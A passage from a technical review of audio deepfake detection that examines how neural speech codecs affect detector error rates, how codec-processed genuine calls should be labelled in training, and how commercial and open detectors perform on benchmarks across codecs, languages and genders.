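| Balanced by auxiliary objective | 15.02% | 11.07–28.35% |
| Balanced by decoder | 11.91% | 6.93–34.01% |
| Balanced by decoder, four times the data, plus ASVspoof 5 | 8.07% | 3.32–23.18% |

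Balancing by decoder means drawing about equal numbers of fakes from time-domain and frequency-domain decoders. The researchers think this makes the detector learn the traces of both, and results from a generator called MaskGCT offer some support. MaskGCT's codec builds on DAC but replaces the decoder with one like Vocos. On one set of MaskGCT speech, detectors trained on two versions of Vocos had EERs of 8.0% and 11.1%. A detector trained on DAC had an EER of 56.9%, no better than chance, even though DAC shares the rest of its design with MaskGCT's codec.

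MaskGCT also produced 576 of the 931 test fakes. Together with two smaller sets that also use frequency-domain decoders, it accounts for about 72% of the fakes, so any training that covers such decoders well lowers the pooled EER. The advantage of balancing is therefore less general than it looks.

Balance also doesn't easily explain why the detector trained on all 31 models did no better than chance. The paper lists 12 of the 31 as having frequency-domain decoders, so these would already make up about 39% of a random sample. Raising that share to 50% seems too small a change to cut the EER from 50% to 11.91%. The researchers call the failure overfitting, but something else about that training run may have contributed. The confidence intervals are also so wide that those of most methods in the table overlap.

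The training speech doesn't always have to come from a matching decoder. The best result on that set of MaskGCT speech, 3.8%, came from training on FACodec, whose decoder works in the time domain. Chen, Du and colleagues suggest that training on a codec that separates content, speaker and rhythm makes the detector more sensitive to all three.

The type of quantiser may affect detection for some generators. Most detectors failed on SimpleSpeech 1 and 2, which use scalar quantisation. On the more natural-sounding clips, the average EER was 68% for detectors trained on single-codebook codecs, 61% for those trained on multi-codebook codecs, and 48% for those trained on scalar codecs. The paper cites this as evidence that matching the quantiser is crucial, but an EER of 48% is close to chance.

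### Where the substitution fails

A re-synthesised recording contains none of the errors that a language model makes in choosing tokens, so a detector trained on such recordings cannot learn them. Chen, Du and colleagues instead trained a detector on the output of a real generator, MaskGCT, using VCTK voices and sentences. Its EER was 0% on other MaskGCT speech made from VCTK, but 12.3% when the voices and sentences came from another collection, and about 24% across all 17 generators. The detector had apparently learned features of the VCTK material as well as those of MaskGCT. Re-synthesis does have the advantage that engineers can easily vary the codec.

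Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Proxy-to-Wild Domain Gap in Deepfake Speech*, name three kinds of mismatch between re-synthesised and generated speech: unfamiliar codec traces, different silences at the ends of clips, and different content and speakers. They also collected 1,366 fakes from 40 other codec-based generators:

| Training | EER, 17 generators | EER, 40 other generators |
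|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 18.92% | 32.06% |
| Three codec models chosen as best | 14.09% | 38.93% |
| Codecs balanced by decoder | 11.91% | 27.07% |
| Large mixed collection of real and fake speech | 3.95% | 22.19% |
| The same, then codecs balanced by decoder | 3.56% | 22.19% |
| The same, with random shifts in the features | 3.00% | 21.80% |

On the other 40 generators, training on speech from the three codec models that had looked best gave worse detection than training on ASVspoof 2019. Training on many kinds of speech helped far more than re-synthesis. Adding re-synthesis to that broader training didn't help until the researchers also randomly varied the detector's internal features during training, and then the gain was only 0.4 points. The researchers suspect that long clips cause part of the difficulty, since some last over two minutes and the detector trained on four-second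 pieces, but they haven't tested this.

Results on a single unseen codec can also conflict. In *What Survives the Codec Shift*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) retrained four published detectors on ASVspoof 2019 and the six training codecs of Codecfake, then tested them on DAC. The detectors had EERs of 15.7% to 28.2%, and with a threshold set on codecs seen in training, they missed 70% to 79% of the DAC fakes. Xie and colleagues had reported an EER of 0.431% on DAC using the same training method as one of the four. The difference may be because Xu, Li and Zhang's training set was about a fifteenth the size of Xie and colleagues' and had only English speech. Even so, the 0.431% result does not reliably indicate how a detector will perform on a new codec.

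Xu and colleagues got better results by removing the voice from each clip, using a program built to separate singing from instruments, and summarising the faint remainder in 127 numbers. That remainder contains background sound, leftover speech and flaws introduced by the separation. Adding these numbers to XLS-R features reduced the EER on DAC to 6.1% and the share of fakes missed to 27.9%.

### Is this only the usual failure on unseen generators?

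Detectors did badly on unfamiliar fakes long before neural codecs, so the results above may show nothing special about codecs. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, offer a way to examine this. They split the rise in error on new data into two parts. If E(a→b) is the EER of a detector trained on a and tested on b, then

hardness = E(new→new) − E(old→old)

difference = E(old→new) − E(new→new)

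and the two add up to the whole rise, E(old→new) − E(old→old). If the new fakes contain less evidence, even a detector trained on them will struggle, and the hardness is large. If the evidence is merely unfamiliar, training on it solves the problem, and the difference is large. Müller, Evans and colleagues tested four detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. On the 2021 deepfake data, the EER rose by 14 to 27 points, almost entirely because of difference. On In-the-Wild, difference explained the whole rise.

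The same sum works for the XLS-R detector and the seven codecs in Codecfake:

hardness = 0.177 − 0.122 = 0.055 points

difference = 41.583 − 0.177 = 41.406 points

The much-quoted fall of 41.406 points is therefore exactly the "difference" part. On this evidence, the objection is largely right. Re-synthesised speech is almost as easy to detect as older fakes once a detector has trained on it, and the old detectors fail because they were not trained on the traces it contains.

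Codec decoders aren't a wholly new kind of program. *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025) calls them "vocoder-like" and traces flaws in both decoders and vocoders to the same upsampling layers. An unseen generator also isn't especially hard to detect just because it is token-based. When Liu and Liu trained a small detector on six generators and tested it on a seventh, the EER was lowest for CosyVoice (0.014%), which generates tokens but finishes with a vocoder, and highest for MeloTTS (6.7%).

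Codecs differ from older synthesis methods in that many generators share one public decoder. Eight of the 17 generators in *CodecFake+*, for example, use EnCodec. A defender can therefore prepare for several generators at once by making training data with the shared decoder, without access to the generators themselves. Engineers had already used vocoders in a similar way.

Codecs also have a legitimate use, which is compressing genuine speech for transmission. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) points out that a detector must handle both this speech and fakes that a codec has decoded. Training on re-synthesised recordings means labelling every codec trace as fake, which *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) links to false alarms on compressed genuine speech.

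### Tracing a fake to its codec

If decoders leave distinct traces, an analyst may be able to work out which codec produced a clip. The simplest method is to train a classifier with one label per codec, but it can only choose among the codecs in its training data. In *Neural Codec Source Tracing*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 11 codecs and added a "none of these" option. Their classifier did well at identifying known codecs and flagging unfamiliar ones, but was unreliable on real recordings from new sources.

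Knowing that a codec is unfamiliar tells an analyst little about it, so *Codec-Based Deepfake Source Tracing via Neural Audio Codec Taxonomy* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one network to classify the quantiser, auxiliary objective and decoder separately. These classifications narrow down which codec was used. Among the 31 codec models in *CodecFake+*, only WavTokenizer has a single codebook, no auxiliary objective and a frequency-domain decoder. Six families, including EnCodec, DAC and SNAC, have several codebooks, no auxiliary objective and a time-domain decoder. In principle, the method can describe a codec that was not in its training data, but its accuracy dropped considerably on unseen codecs and generators.

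In *Towards Neural Audio Codec Source Parsing*, Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2025) propose estimating a codec's number of quantisers, bandwidth and sampling rate instead of assigning it to a category. Such estimates could separate codecs that share a general design. In Codecfake, for example, EnCodec used eight quantisers at 24,000 samples per second, and DAC used nine at 44,000.

Correctly identifying the codec used to make a clip isn't enough to identify the generator. Eight of the 17 generators in *CodecFake+* use EnCodec, so its traces alone can't show which of them made a clip. Nor do the traces prove that the clip is fake, because a real recording compressed with EnCodec has been through the same decoder.

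## Genuine speech that has passed through a neural codec

The same codec can produce the waveform of a fake or carry a genuine call, so engineers training a detector must decide how to label genuine recordings that the codec has re-synthesised. If they label these recordings as spoofed, the detector may catch more fakes made with that codec but also reject honest callers whose speech passed through it. Labelling them as bona fide makes those rejections less likely, but the detector may stop using the codec's traces to identify fakes and miss some as a result.

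### How common neural codecs are in calls

Most calls don't use a neural codec yet. According to the software company Fora Soft, neural codecs in October 2026 mainly turned speech into tokens for voice AI, while Opus still carried most real-time calls. This is one vendor's assessment, but it fits how Opus has developed. When releasing Opus 1.5, its developers said they would rather add neural networks to the existing codec than design a new one, because deploying a new codec can be slow and painful. They also report that Opus 1.6, released in December 2025, can sound better than EnCodec at 9,000 bits per second and above. There is therefore little reason to switch where bandwidth is plentiful.

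The additions to Opus create a milder version of the same problem. One optional network generates the frequencies from 8,000 to 20,000 Hz, which the sender did not transmit. Another feature sends a compact description of recent speech, from which a neural vocoder can rebuild lost stretches. *Deep Audio Redundancy (DRED) Extension for the Opus Codec* (Valin and Buethe, 2026), the standard for this feature, was still a draft in June. Microsoft Teams uses a deep-learning model to fill gaps of up to 80 milliseconds, according to Texas State University's *Microsoft Teams maintains audio quality even in challenging network scenarios*. A genuine call can therefore contain short pieces of generated sound even if it doesn't use a neural codec.

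Product names are a poor guide to what a codec does. Dani and Srinivasan (2021), in *Satin*, introduced Microsoft's codec for Teams and Skype as "AI-powered", which could mean anything from a full neural codec to a conventional one with a small network attached. A moderator says in the Microsoft forum thread *Inquiry regarding Teams Media Codecs, Protocols, and Unlisted IP Ranges* that Satin is the Teams default, "as far as I know". MLow, the codec that Meta (2024) built for calls in its apps, is short for "Meta Low Bitrate", not machine learning.

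Neural codecs have the clearest advantage on very slow connections. Google announced one for this purpose in 2021 (Luebs and Brettle, *Lyra*, 2021). The most demanding case now is a phone call through a geostationary satellite, almost 36,000 kilometres away. 3GPP's *Study on Ultra Low Bit rate Speech Codecs* (2025), a draft from the body that writes mobile phone standards, assumes a total of 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second for such a call. The lowest rate of any existing 3GPP codec is 4,750 bits per second.

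In a listening test for that study, 24 people rated Mimi at 1,100 bits per second and SNAC at 980 about as highly as, or slightly higher than, a conventional phone codec at 9,600. 3GPP still considered none of the existing codecs a complete candidate, partly because no neural codec in the comparison had the necessary protection against transmission errors or could stop transmitting during pauses. In June 2026, a 3GPP meeting in Singapore approved work on an AI-based codec for satellite calls, according to *The new work*, a chapter of the online guide *Inside one plenary*. The meeting left open the legal questions about the data needed to train it.

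Companies have started using neural codecs for calls without a standard. In July 2025, the satellite operator Skylo connected a call between its own network and a mobile network using an AI-powered codec, according to Via Satellite's *Skylo Reports Voice Call Over its Narrowband NTN Network* (2025). The German institute Fraunhofer IIS developed the codec, called NESC, and says Skylo's network has more than 8 million activated devices, though that figure doesn't show how many people make calls through NESC. Pipeline reports a demonstration of NESC for calls from Toyota cars, at 1,000 bits per second or less.

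Even rare use of neural codecs in genuine calls can cause many false alarms. Suppose ten calls in a thousand are fake, and 2% of the genuine ones have been through a neural codec. A detector that rejects every call with codec traces would wrongly reject about 20 genuine calls, twice the number of fakes.

### Which label works better

*How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, from February 2026, tests both labels. The researchers extended ASVspoof 5 with fakes from six token-based generators. Four of these use a codec that could also carry a call:

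- MARS5 uses EnCodec
- Sesame's CSM uses Mimi
- OpenAudio S1-mini uses DAC
- Llasa uses XCodec2

The researchers also passed genuine recordings through these four codecs. The other two generators, CosyVoice 2 and Chatterbox, share a tokeniser that has no standard decoder, which makes it unsuitable for compressing calls.

The new data was hard for existing detectors. A detector that combined XLS-R with AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 5, had an EER of 9.07% on the ASVspoof 5 test data. On the new fakes, its EER was 33.09% when the genuine recordings were untouched and 45.33% when they had been through a codec.

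The researchers then trained the same kind of detector on the new data, with fakes from every generator except Llasa and Chatterbox, and with no re-synthesised recordings. Its EER was 10.67% with untouched genuine speech and 22.06% with re-synthesised genuine speech. The EER for re-synthesised speech varied by codec: 31.03% for Mimi, 24.50% for EnCodec, 17.75% for DAC and 10.92% for XCodec2. The training fakes came from generators that use the first three codecs but not XCodec2. The detector had apparently learned to associate those three codecs with forgery, which made it harder to tell genuine speech re-synthesised with them from fakes. It handled genuine speech re-synthesised with XCodec2 better, but did poorly on fakes from Llasa, which uses that codec, with an EER of 23.75%.

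To compare the labels, the researchers replaced each genuine training clip, with a probability of one half, by a version that had been through one codec. They labelled that version either bona fide or spoofed. In the tests, re-synthesised genuine speech always counted as bona fide. These are the resulting EERs over all six generators:

| Codec added in training | Label | Untouched genuine speech | Re-synthesised genuine speech |
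|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.67% | 22.06% |
| EnCodec | bona fide | 10.97% | 14.96% |
| EnCodec | spoofed | 12.43% | 27.43% |
| DAC | bona fide | 7.86% | 13.37% |
| DAC | spoofed | 15.98% | 30.60% |
| Mimi | bona fide | 8.67% | 11.29% |
| Mimi | spoofed | 11.50% | 26.97% |
| XCodec2 | bona fide | 12.68% | 21.73% |
| XCodec2 | spoofed | 11.25% | 21.33% |

For EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, the "bona fide" label gave better results in both columns. It also improved results on codecs other than the one added, probably because the genuine speech used in training now contained codec traces, so the detector could no longer use them as a shortcut.

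Labelling codec-processed genuine speech as "spoofed" in training, which was meant to help catch fakes, made the EER worse even when the genuine speech in the test was untouched. DAC's output is so close to the original that a detector trained to classify it as fake also gives ordinary recordings lower scores, meaning it rates them less likely to be bona fide. The average score of untouched genuine speech dropped from 4.5 to 0.7.

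The researchers advise choosing the label by the codec's purpose. They recommend "bona fide" for codecs built for compression, such as EnCodec and DAC, provided that the training data also includes fakes from the matching generators, and "spoofed" for codecs built for speech generation. Results for individual generators support the second recommendation. Labelling Mimi-processed speech "bona fide" raised the EER for fakes from CSM, which uses Mimi, from 7.50% to 14.25%, while labelling it "spoofed" lowered the EER to 6.17%. For Llasa, which uses XCodec2, the "bona fide" label raised the EER from 23.75% to 30.93%, and the "spoofed" label lowered it to 20.50%.

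This advice is risky for Mimi. When the researchers labelled speech that had been through Mimi as spoofed, the EER for genuine speech passed through the codec rose from 31.03% to 36.52%, compared with 13.17% when they labelled it as genuine. The advice therefore works only while few people make calls through Mimi, one of the codecs that did best in 3GPP's listening test. The researchers regard codecs that are good at both compression and generation as the main unsolved problem.

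### Seven codecs and a consistency penalty

*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, from October 2026, covers more codecs and more detectors. The researchers took the genuine and fake clips in ASVspoof 2019, In-the-Wild and the older Fake-or-Real collection, passed them through seven neural codecs, and kept each clip's original label.

The baseline detector, built on XLS-R and trained on uncompressed speech, had an EER of 0.34% on ASVspoof 2019. After compression, the EER averaged 6.92% over the seven codecs, ranging from 0.75% for DAC to 21.10% for WavTokenizer. On In-the-Wild, compression raised the EER from 8.28% to an average of 23.53%.

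Low-bitrate conventional codecs can impair detection as much as neural codecs can. At 12,000 bits per second, a mixture of MP3, AAC and Opus raised the baseline's EER to 7.97% on ASVspoof 2019 and 25.13% on In-the-Wild. At 96,000 bits per second, conventional compression had almost no effect.

The researchers also tested seven published detectors and concluded that those trained on re-synthesised speech were the most fragile. On ASVspoof 2019, the three detectors with such training had average EERs of 17.6% to 30.2% after neural compression, compared with 6.2% to 9.3% for the other four. One of the three rose from 0.15% to 30.23%. On In-the-Wild, however, the ranges were nearly the same, at 24% to 38% for the first group and 25% to 38% for the second. Some detectors in the second group already performed poorly on uncompressed speech there, so their error rates had less room to rise.

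As a remedy, the researchers trained the detector on pairs, each consisting of a clip and the same clip after compression. Both have the same label, and an extra term in the loss penalises any difference between their internal features z and z′:

loss = classification error + 0.7 · |z − z′|

If the features are (0.2, 0.9) for the original and (0.5, 0.7) for the compressed clip, the differences add up to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the penalty is 0.35. The detector can lower the penalty only by producing similar features for both clips, which means ignoring what the codec changed. After training, it needs only the clip it is classifying.

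The researchers trained one version with each codec and another with all seven, picking one at random for every clip. The table compares the baseline with two of these versions. Higgs is a recent codec for speech, music and other sounds, and the last two rows show tests on generated speech:

| Test data | Baseline | Pairs from Higgs | Pairs from all seven codecs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, uncompressed | 0.34% | 0.21% | 1.13% |
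| ASVspoof 2019, seven codecs | 6.92% | 5.39% | 5.15% |
| In-the-Wild, uncompressed | 8.28% | 7.28% | 18.04% |
| In-the-Wild, seven codecs | 23.53% | 19.34% | 23.44% |
| Fake-or-Real, uncompressed | 11.35% | 5.65% | 2.24% |
| Fake-or-Real, seven codecs | 41.93% | 30.93% | 9.82% |
| Generators in *CodecFake+* | 21.81% | 22.65% | 31.28% |
| Generators in the February study | 29.39% | 26.35% | 23.09% |

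The headline result is a fall in the average EER under neural compression from 28.67%, the average for the published detectors, to 12.77%. The researchers' own baseline averaged 24.13%, and nearly all of the improvement over it came from the Fake-or-Real dataset. On the In-the-Wild dataset, training with all seven codecs hardly changed the EER for compressed speech and more than doubled it for uncompressed speech.

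Training with Higgs alone brought smaller gains but had almost no downside. It also gives better evidence about performance on unfamiliar codecs, because six of the seven test codecs were absent from its training data, while the other version was trained on all seven.

The rows for generated speech show that the penalty can make detection worse. On the *CodecFake+* generators, the version trained with all seven codecs did worse than the baseline. The best of the published detectors trained on re-synthesised speech had an EER of 3.67% on those generators, but its EER on ASVspoof 2019 rose to 30.23% after compression. Neither approach has yet produced a detector that both catches codec-generated speech and accepts compressed genuine speech.

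### Real speech called fake, and fake speech called real

A higher EER doesn't show whether a codec has made real speech look fake or fake speech look real. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, separated these effects by compressing only one side at a time:

H₁ = EER for compressed genuine speech against untouched fakes

H₂ = EER for untouched genuine speech against compressed fakes

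Suppose a detector gives genuine clips scores around 80 and fakes scores around 20. If a codec pulls the genuine clips down to 25 and leaves the fakes at 20, H₁ is high and H₂ is low, and honest callers bear the cost. If another codec leaves the genuine clips at 75 but lifts the fakes to 70, H₂ is high, and more clones get through. (Each EER has its own threshold, so H₁ and H₂ don't add up to the ordinary EER.)

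With AASIST on ASVspoof 2019, DAC and EnCodec caused the first kind of error at low bit rates, while X-Codec, which also encodes semantic information, mainly caused the second. When both real and fake speech were compressed with DAC at 500 bits per second, the EER was 63.47%, so the detector tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real speech.

A low H₂ doesn't prove that a codec preserves the evidence of synthesis. DAC may erase that evidence and leave traces of its own that the detector also treats as signs of a fake. In that case, the detector would reject the fake because of DAC's traces, and it would also reject genuine speech that had passed through DAC.

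The design of XCodec2 may partly explain why genuine speech that had been through it caused few extra errors in the February study. The researchers attributed this to the lack of XCodec2 fakes in the training data. But the fakes in ASVspoof 2019 predate all of these codecs, and X-Codec, an earlier codec from the same lead developer, still made genuine speech look less suspicious than DAC did.

### A codec that preserves the evidence

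Kim, Park and colleagues changed the codec instead of the detector. They froze DAC and inserted small trainable networks before and after its quantiser, which made it 1.75% larger. The training loss rewards good sound, as usual, but it also includes the verdict of a frozen AASIST detector on the decoded clip:

detector loss = max(0, 0.5 − y · s)

Here s is the detector's score, rescaled so that its threshold is 0, and y is 1 for a genuine clip and −1 for a fake. A genuine clip with a score of 0.2 after decoding adds 0.3 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.7 adds nothing. A fake with a score of 0.2 is on the wrong side of the threshold and adds 0.7. Other terms in the loss keep the detector's internal features, and the broad shape of a fake's spectrum, close to those of the original clip. The codec needs the labels only during training, and in use it processes every call the same way.

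At 500 bits per second, the EERs on ASVspoof 2019 were:

| Detector | Original DAC | Adapted DAC |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST (used in training) | 63.47% | 13.66% |
| AASIST-L | 45.93% | 14.78% |
| RawNet2 | 25.74% | 13.20% |

The gain for RawNet2 matters most, because AASIST-L is only a smaller version of the detector used in training. The adapted codec scored about the same on automatic measures of sound quality as a version trained without the detector, but there was no listening test. The adapted codec was also trained and tested on a single, old collection of fakes, and an EER of 13% or more is still high for a bank.

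A bank can't adopt this remedy by itself. Makers of phones and calling apps would have to build it in, or a standards body would have to require it. The adapted codec keeps DAC's data format and bit rate, which should make the change easier. Adapting only the encoder brought much of the benefit, but the best average result required changes at both ends of the call.

3GPP's work on a satellite codec would be a natural opportunity to address the detection of synthetic speech, but the general requirements in its draft study do not include it. They cover bit rate, sound quality, computing load, network conditions and compatibility with existing phone codecs.

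### Where a codec-trace detector goes wrong

The table shows the extreme case of a detector that rejects every clip with traces of a neural codec and accepts everything else. Most real detectors also use other evidence, so their mistakes are less regular.

| | No neural codec | Neural codec |
|---|---|---|
| **Real speech** | Accepts it: correct | Rejects it: **wrong**, an honest caller is turned away |
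| **Generated speech** | Accepts it: **wrong**, a fake made with a vocoder gets through | Rejects it: correct |

If a satellite network sent every call through a neural codec, this detector would reject every caller, including genuine ones.

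## How reliable detection is on new generators and real calls

By late 2026, the best detectors make few mistakes on most public test sets, including collections of codec-processed speech that earlier detectors failed on in 2024. Their error rates still vary widely with the language, the recording conditions and the kind of fake. Because nearly all real calls are genuine, even a detector with a small error rate raises far more false alarms than correct ones.

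### Speech DF Arena and Teffic-Audio

Speech DF Arena is a public leaderboard that compares detectors on the same 14 test sets, including four from the ASVspoof contests, four from the ADD contests, In-the-Wild and Codecfake. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, for 12 open detectors and three commercial ones. Nearly all the open detectors were trained only on ASVspoof 2019. The best open detector overall, SLS with XLS-R features, had an EER of 0.23% on ASVspoof 2019 and 33.43% on Codecfake.

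The organisers rank detectors by pooled EER, which they calculate by merging the scores from all 14 sets and finding a single threshold. Suppose a detector scores genuine clips above 70 and fakes below 60 in one set, but genuine clips between 40 and 60 and fakes below 30 in another. Its EER is 0% on each, since a threshold of 65 separates the first set and 35 separates the second, but no one threshold works for both. Pooled EER counts the resulting errors, so it is closer to what an operator would experience. It also gives larger sets more weight.

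In July 2026, the detector described in *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked first with a pooled EER of 1.454%. The best open detector of the year before had 15.68%. VELMA-2, from the company Modulate, was a close second with a pooled EER of 1.586%, and its average EER over the 14 separate sets was lower than Teffic-Audio's, at 1.104% compared with 1.236%.

Teffic-Audio has a standard design, and Lin and colleagues attribute most of its success to how they trained it. They added one measure at a time:

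| Training | Pooled EER | ASVspoof 5 | Codecfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 collections of fake speech merged, clips drawn at random | 7.159% | 19.650% | 0.097% |
| + balanced sampling | 6.456% | 17.840% | 0.144% |
| + more bona fide speech | 5.435% | 13.630% | 0.235% |
| + varied augmentation | 1.454% | 1.405% | 0.748% |

With balanced sampling, each round of training uses 1,000 fakes from each generator, so that the largest collections don't dominate. It also uses as many genuine clips as fakes, spread evenly over their sources. The extra genuine speech came to about 1.9 million recordings. Augmentation alters half of the training clips with echo, noise, filtering, lost packets or one of nine codecs.

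Augmentation made by far the biggest difference, mostly on ASVspoof 5. Several of the codecs it uses, including EnCodec, Opus and MP3, also appear in the ASVspoof 5 test, so part of the gain comes from training on the same conditions as the test. On Codecfake, augmentation made the detector slightly worse, possibly because the labels conflict. In the training data from Codecfake, real recordings passed through EnCodec are labelled fake, while the augmentation passes other real recordings through EnCodec and keeps them labelled bona fide.

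The encoder also affects the error rate. With the same training, the pooled EER was 6.079% when XLS-R replaced Teffic-Audio's w2v-BERT 2.0 encoder, and 15.668% for AASIST, which has no pre-trained encoder. The AASIST result was still less than half the error rate of the AASIST version on the leaderboard.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their training data include the official training parts of some of the 14 collections. The 1.454% is therefore a poor estimate of performance on entirely new material. However, the detector also did well on two collections it did not train on, In-the-Wild (1.321%) and SONAR (0.251%).

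### Good averages and bad test sets

In October 2026, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, compared 29 systems on five test sets. They took 25 of the results from Speech DF Arena and added four versions of their own detector, which uses the speech recogniser Whisper. The table shows four of their systems, plus Teffic-Audio's results on the same sets:

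| System | In-the-Wild | FakeOrReal | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021, telephone | ADD 2022, track 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoLEx | 0.03% | 0.18% | 0.28% | 6.33% | 31.94% |
| SpeakSure | 1.28% | 0.27% | 0.04% | 0.08% | 15.14% |
| Resemble Detect-3B | 1.35% | 2.34% | 2.53% | 3.02% | 9.96% |
| Cui and colleagues' best | 3.14% | 0.49% | 0.93% | 1.12% | 1.87% |
| Teffic-Audio | 1.32% | 0.97% | 0.24% | 2.04% | 7.03% |

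MoLEx makes almost no errors on In-the-Wild but is wrong about a third of the time on ADD 2022, a set of distorted Mandarin speech. A buyer who compared detectors only on In-the-Wild would choose MoLEx without learning about its high error rate on ADD 2022.

Cui and colleagues credit their low error on ADD 2022 to two new components. But their smaller detector had an EER of 3.11% there without either component, so most of the advantage must come from the Whisper encoder or from training on about 709,000 English and Chinese clips. Chinese training data can't be the whole explanation, because Teffic-Audio had plenty of it and still had an EER of 7.03%. Over the five sets, their best detector averages 1.51%, VELMA-2 1.62% and Teffic-Audio 2.32%. They left the last two out of their comparison. (They also miscopied a few results for weak systems. AASIST's 51.06% on ADD 2022, for example, is really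 its Codecfake figure.)

### The newest generators

Public test sets age quickly, and developers can study them. The evaluation company Podonos therefore keeps its labels private and tests detectors on speech from about 25 current generators, including ElevenLabs, F5-TTS and Chatterbox. Half of the 4,524 clips are real. Each detector has to use its own preset threshold, as it would in service. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, reproduce the results of 29 October for 28 systems, of which these are nine:

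| Detector | Real clips called fake | Fakes missed | Clips declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Hiya | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Corsound AI | 1.0% | 23.1% | 14.3% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% | 0% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% | 17.2% |
| NII AntiDeepfake (open) | 0.4% | 58.6% | 0% |
| AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019 (open) | 52.6% | 51.1% | 0% |

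Detection has improved quickly, from two systems that were at least 95% accurate in May to 13 in October. But the commercial detectors in the October test still varied widely. One missed no fakes, another missed nearly a third, and another rejected half of all real speakers. Most of the free detectors were about as accurate as guessing.

Neural Defend, the company behind the report, makes the winning detector, ARCAS. Like all recent commercial entrants, it ran its own detector and sent the predictions to Podonos for scoring. The result is weaker evidence than one from a test that Podonos runs from start to finish.

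Some detectors do not assess short clips. Reality Defender gave no verdict on any clip under 1.5 seconds, and Podonos left clips without a verdict out of the error rates. Such a detector may therefore be unable to assess a caller who answers only "yes" or "speaking".

### Phone lines, rooms and edited recordings

Podonos has also prepared two telephone versions of its clips, but had published no results for them by the end of October. The best available figures come from Neural Defend's own tests on ten public collections. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, report an EER of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5. The EER was 0.05% for uncompressed clips, 0.13% with the AMR codec of older mobile calls, 0.29% with low-bandwidth Opus, and 0.35% after MP3 followed by EnCodec. If these results carry over to real networks, telephone compression is no longer a serious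 obstacle for the best detectors.

Room acoustics seem to be harder for detectors. When Dowerah and colleagues added simulated echo to ASVspoof 5, the EERs of three leading open detectors rose by about half. For the EchoFake collection, researchers played fakes through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. ARCAS caught 99.84% of the original fakes but only 57.62% of the re-recorded ones. Holding a phone to a laptop speaker has much the same effect, even if the person isn't trying to evade detection.

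ARCAS also did worse on clips from social media, which have usually been edited and repeatedly compressed. On ML-ITW, a collection from seven platforms, it missed 21% of the fakes and had an EER of 11.05%. The EER ranged from 2.4% for Spanish to 28.7% for Portuguese. It was 28.5% for Russian, but there were only 44 Russian fakes. Many of the missed fakes got scores close to "certainly real", so a different threshold would not catch them.

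Detection is least reliable on edited recordings, as expected when a detector gives one score for the whole clip. In LlamaPartialSpoof, a collection of real recordings with synthetic phrases spliced in, ARCAS caught 95% of clips that were at least half synthetic but only 4% of those that were less than a tenth synthetic. A negative result is therefore very weak evidence that no single word has been changed.

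These figures mostly concern fakes that nobody had tailored to the detector, and deliberate evasion can make the error rates higher.

### Languages beyond English and Chinese

Two 2026 benchmarks test codec re-synthesised speech in other languages. Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM*, passed recordings in 12 Indian languages through codecs such as EnCodec, DAC and Mimi. Chetia Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the SEA Gap*, did the same for Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil and Hindi. Both teams first tested AASIST after training it on earlier codec collections, and then trained new detectors with speech in the languages concerned:

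| | Indian languages | South-East Asian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST on its original collection | 10.13% | 6.76% |
| The same detector on the new languages | 40.32% | 28.13% |
| AASIST after training on the new languages | 12.47% | 15.74% |
| Best new detector, after the same training | 3.27% | 2.78% |
| Best new detector, on codecs absent from its training | 5.23% | 3.17% |

Differences between languages explain only part of the original detector's failure, although both papers attribute it to them. The microphones, speakers and background noise changed as well. When Girish and colleagues reversed the test, AASIST trained on Indian speech had an EER of 29.81% on the English collection. It fails in both directions, so the problem isn't that Indian languages are inherently harder. Their new detector, which uses Whisper and a second speech model, did much better, with an EER of 7.43%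 on Indian speech when trained only on English.

The practical danger may be false alarms. In Neural Defend's tests, ARCAS labelled 22.3% of real Polish recordings as fake, but no more than 4.4% in any of the seven other languages in the same collection. It detected 99.998% of more than 740,000 fakes in a separate collection covering Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu, but that collection contains no real speech, so the false-alarm rate in those languages is unknown.

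### Gender and missing labels

In *What You Train Is What You Get*, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) trained 384 small detectors on ASVspoof 5 data with different proportions of women and men. Each learned to recognise one of the 32 attacks. With WavLM features, the average EERs were:

| Training speech | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 2.78% | 4.69% |
| Men only | 5.06% | 2.78% |
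| Both, in full | 2.23% | 2.18% |

Detectors did worse on the gender with less training speech in 31 of the 32 attacks, which probably explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether detectors favour women or men. Training on both genders nearly removed the average difference, but a gap remained for 20 attacks, with detectors doing worse on women in some and on men in others. With plain spectrograms instead of WavLM features, a gap remained for only two attacks. Fursule and colleagues suspect that WavLM learned to encode gender before it was trained to detect fakes.

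They also tried six ways of setting the threshold, and none changed the difference in EER, because EER doesn't depend on the operator's threshold. Callers notice the false rejection rate, and separate thresholds can help with that. The group's earlier method reduced the difference in false alarms between women and men by 54 to 75% when the training data were balanced. With unbalanced data, it made a combined measure of both kinds of error less equal.

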